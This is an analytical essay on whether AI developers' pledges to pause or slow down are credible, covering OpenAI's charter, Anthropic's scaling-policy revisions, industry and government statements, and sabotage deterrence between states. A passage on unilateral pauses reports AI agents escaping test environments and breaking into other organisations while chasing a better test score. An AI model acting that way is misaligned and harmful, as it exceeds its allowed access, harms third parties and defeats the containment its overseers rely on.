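An AI developer's statement that it will slow down, or that it never will, affects a rival only if the rival believes it. In judging such statements, it helps to ask whether the developer could back out, whether rivals could check that it was keeping its word, whether it left them a response they could accept, and what happened next.

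### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

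OpenAI's promise resembles the earlier proposal in which a developer that is behind pauses so that the leader can take more care. The other project would lose a competitor and gain a helper without having to do anything in return. But OpenAI might not keep the promise. In the earlier example, the developer that was behind did better by racing if its chance of winning was above about 24%. OpenAI could still have a 40% chance against a rival with a 55% chance, and by the example's threshold it would then prefer to race.

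OpenAI also decides for itself whether another project is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to success, so it can keep competing without openly breaking the promise. Rivals can see that it is still competing, but they can't tell whether it believes that no project has met the conditions.

OpenAI has not announced that any project has met the conditions in its charter under which it would stop and assist. By September 2026 its leaders were speaking openly of the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and a researcher leaving Anthropic accused the two companies of racing each other to superintelligence. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which sets out what guides the company, includes no promise to stop and assist. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods of working with governments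 and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. He also said it would be open about when and why its principles changed, which would still let OpenAI retreat from a principle if it announced the change.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

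Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that even the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people read the policy as a binding promise to pause.

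Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. It said that if one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and turned most of the stronger ones it had promised into recommendations for the whole industry.

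The new policy also has an appendix about competitors. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it contains three conditional commitments:

| What Anthropic would have to know | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
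| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two commitments apply only to models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams. Neither requires Anthropic to delay if it is in a close race with a careless competitor, even though precautions are most likely to suffer in a close race. A single careless competitor cancels the second commitment. If each of four competitors independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four meet it is only 41%.

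Anthropic can still pause when no commitment requires it to, and says it would strongly consider doing so. That freedom may protect the public, but a rival can't rely on it.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that binding promises about a fast-changing technology are hard to get right and can commit a company to measures that don't improve safety. The old policy seemed to require protection against attacks by states within about two years. He thought Anthropic could achieve this only by stopping AI development, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

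Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to slow down. He expected a long period in which a developer could no longer show that the risk was low but could not yet convince others that it was high. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that paused because of such inconclusive evidence would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

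Karnofsky's defence differs from Anthropic's on whether the race is a coordination problem. Anthropic describes a collective action problem, which suggests that it would do more if others did. Karnofsky wrote that he does not see the race that way, and that improving coordination was not a main purpose of such policies. If he is right, some rivals would build AI regardless of what Anthropic offered, and the conditions for its commitments would seldom be met.

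When the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* post also appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that if Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, it had never committed itself. One said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal.

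Schelling's account of promises supports the objection, because it holds that only the other party should be able to release the promiser. Anthropic's board can change the policy itself after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. The company therefore faced only a revoking cost, the embarrassment of retreating in public. Some people did lose trust in the company, but this was not enough to prevent the change.

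A larger penalty might not have helped, because Anthropic itself measured whether its models had crossed the thresholds. Suppose a company would lose 50 by pausing and 20 by openly breaking its promise. It could also falsely claim that its model was still below the threshold. If outsiders would discover the truth one time in four, and the company would then lose 60, it would lose 15 on average by making the false claim, less than under either alternative. Raising the penalty for an open breach from 20 to 100 changes nothing, because the company would still make the false claim. The bet in Schelling's house sale avoided this problem because everyone could see the price.

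These figures are invented, but Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for the change. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) had said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than the company would like. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

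Williams and Freund thought it better to admit the constraint than to retain a promise that Anthropic would not carry out. They were less worried than others about losing the promise because they had never expected the company to pause. But they saw two drawbacks. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will attract less attention than a pause, which would have been a credible signal of danger. Other companies that had copied the policy might also weaken their own versions without adding anything in return.

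### Pledges that depend on others

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, especially once AI systems begin designing their successors.

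The signatories made no promise about their own conduct that they could later break. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They wanted a way to make a conditional pledge work. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want a neutral, government-backed system to verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules.

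Governments can restrain a company without relying on its promises. That summer, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. But each restriction applied to only one developer, under rules that Nolan described as few and opaque, so the restrictions gave companies no reason to expect that their rivals would be treated the same way.

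In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further than the employees. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development and to keep cooperating until safety work had overtaken the race for capability.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

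1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine its training methods.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent such an agreement.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with China.

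Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman replied in a post the same day that it was a great idea and "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He gave no date and named no evaluators. According to Alberto (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal, but only Altman announced that his company would take the step.

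Altman's promise is easy to check, because outsiders can ask the evaluators whether they have access. It is also easy to match, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. That probably explains why a rival answered within hours, when no rival had slowed down in response to Anthropic's calls for a slowdown. Evaluators could also make secret racing harder, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. But they would have to tell other companies how fast a company was developing its AI, not just whether it was following its own safety rules.

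The second step needs more of the industry to agree. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta may hold this view sincerely, but the view also allows it to gain ground if other companies slow down.

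On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies that disagreed about a slowdown could all sign because the accord did not require one. Any company can withdraw, and no court will enforce the accord.

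Amodei published a second essay on pacing later in the year. He proposed five elements as a minimum for AI legislation and argued that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its principles. He also described how recruits can spread a good practice by telling the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for it, which makes those companies more interested in it. In the December 2026 commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepted that this happens but objected that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Competition for recruits can spread practices that are visible and require little sacrifice, but Amodei's example gives no reason to expect it to spread a long pause, which might make a company lose its place in the race.

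### What governments said in reply

Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Bessent was treating China as an obstinate type, and a Chinese lead as about as bad as a disaster. Those assumptions make pausing alone a mistake, but they are a weaker objection to a conditional offer. If the United States promised to pause only when it could verify that China had paused, it would lose little if China refused, and China's response would show whether Bessent was right.

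Amodei's plan gives China a reason to refuse. He wants democratic countries to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment while they slow down, so that China can't overtake them. This makes a slowdown safer for the leader, but it requires the laggard to accept a permanent disadvantage. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global governance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites a model of a two-player race in which a laggard sprints while the leader pauses. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting if it fears a catastrophe more, but not if it has fewer chips.

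Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted an agreement. According to the article, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance, as they could detect atmospheric tests. Amodei compared a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors to the American and Soviet agreements on missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The two governments could more easily agree to a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, at the other end of Amodei's scale, because neither would give up much, though breaches would still be hard to detect.

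### Pauses that companies made alone

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed parts of their work in 2026 without asking anyone else to do so. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests. On 31 August the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

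In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without any assurance about its rivals. But they were brief or limited, and each company had its own reasons to prevent another breach, which could lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. A two-week pause uses up only a quarter of a two-month lead, so a company's willingness to pause that long is little evidence that it would stop for a year.

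No rival is publicly known to have slowed down because OpenAI or Anthropic had. Neither company offered its pause in exchange for one by its rivals, so a rival that kept going broke no agreement and lost nothing by it. OpenAI itself released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. The attack on Hugging Face influenced competitors more than the pause that followed it. Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down. The other was that AI systems had begun to speed up their own development.

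OpenAI had also promised in its safety policy that if a model reached a "critical" level of danger, it would pause development until it had better controls. In July several outside experts told Fortune that the breach might already have crossed that line, but OpenAI did not confirm this. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and two days later OpenAI began releasing the model with limits on its cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI did admit that the condition for a pause had been met, which counts against the fear that developers will always deny it. But it also judged whether its new controls were good enough, so the promise delayed the release only for as long as OpenAI thought necessary.

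### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which was using its Claude models, use them for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that the department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the department's classified networks.

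Anthropic's refusal was partial because it left the department every other use of Claude. Suppose Claude was worth 100 to the department without limits and 90 with them. If no other company could supply a similar model, the department would do better to accept the limits than to get nothing. If OpenAI's model was worth 95 to it under looser terms, it would do better to switch. A rival supplier therefore weakened Anthropic's position even though Anthropic's demand had not changed.

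If moving to a new supplier cost the department 20, OpenAI's model would be worth only 75, and the department should have kept Claude. It might still drop Claude to show other suppliers that they would lose business by setting limits, but on these figures, deterring them would have to be worth more than 15. The label fits this motive, because the department could have changed suppliers without one.

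OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics said that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. If the critics were right, Anthropic kept its own models out of uses it objected to but did not prevent those uses. It could have prevented them only if other capable suppliers had also refused. Unlike a slowdown, a joint refusal would be fairly easy to check if the contracts were public, but each supplier would gain by accepting while the others refused.

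Anthropic gained users in the days after the refusal, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of app downloads. The company had weakened its promise to pause during the same period, so its customers do not seem to have punished it much for inconsistency. Snyder and Borghard found much the same in international crises. But downloads are only a rough measure of customers' reactions, and many new users may never have heard of the promise.

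Anthropic still signed the White House accord seven months after its dispute with the administration. A clash over one contract is less destructive than the breakdowns in most of the earlier models, because both sides can still bargain over other things.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

States could also try to stop a rival's AI project by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. No state would make such a bid, because it would expect to be sabotaged. The three argued that sabotage is easy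 enough that states already deter each other in this way.

The proposal has an advantage over a nuclear threat because a state that fears a rival's AI project may have good reason to go through with sabotaging it. In that case, Schelling would call the state's statement a warning rather than a threat. But sabotage could start a war, so the two limits on a risky threat still apply.

Suppose that if a state completes its project, it gains 100 and its rival loses 100. If sabotage destroys the project, the state loses 50. Attempted sabotage may also start a war in which each side loses another 1,000. If the attempt works half the time, the state expects to gain 25 from going ahead, before counting the risk of war, so it will stop only if that risk is above 2.5%. Sabotage reduces the rival's expected loss by 50, so the rival will attempt it only if the risk of war is below 5%.

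| Chance that sabotage works | Risk of war needed to stop the project | Largest risk the rival would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 70% | None | 7% |

Deterrence is therefore possible in this example only if sabotage works more than 40% of the time. If it works more than two thirds of the time, the state will stop even without a danger of war. So the proposal depends heavily on whether sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe. A state can make sabotage harder by hiding its project, spreading the work over many sites or defending its data centres, but each step would also worry its rival.

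Because it is hard to tell one use of a data centre from another, a rival may attack by mistake, so a state could still be in danger after stopping its project. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being attacked even after stopping, and sabotage works half the time. The risk of war needed to make it stop then rises from 2.5% to 3.75%. Inspections could reduce such mistakes, but states that trusted each other enough to let inspectors in might also be able to agree on a slowdown without threats.

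An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, argues more broadly against relying on deterrence. It places the United States and China in the "suicide region" described earlier, where each races despite the danger. The article is about deterrence in general, not sabotage in particular, but the example shows how the argument applies to both. If winning were worth 1,000 instead of 100, and the loser lost as much, a state facing sabotage that worked half the time would stop only if the risk of war were above 47.5%. Its rival would accept a risk of up to 50%.

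These higher stakes also make the rival's warning more believable, since the rival would now run almost any risk to avoid losing, but two states that both accept such risks could easily end up at war through a small misjudgement. The proposal is easier to defend if states can act early, when a project is still far from success and a minor cyberattack would be enough to delay it. They would then have to agree on, or at least guess correctly, where the line lies between ordinary AI development and a bid for dominance. Otherwise a state can cross it by accident, and its rival may have to choose between attacking over a doubtful case and letting others conclude that it will never attack.
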